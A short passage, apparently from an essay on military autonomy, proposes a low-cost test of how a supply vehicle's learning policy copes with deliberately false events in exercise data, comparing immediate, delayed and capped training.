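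An army could extend such an exercise to test learning at little extra cost. Engineers would train one copy of the supply vehicle's policy on the exercise recordings as they arrived, without being told which events were false. They would train a second copy after holding the recordings for two weeks, and a third with a cap on each place's contribution. Once the organisers revealed which events were false, the army could compare how far each copy had been misled and how quickly it had learned the genuine changes. None of the programmes described here has published such a test.
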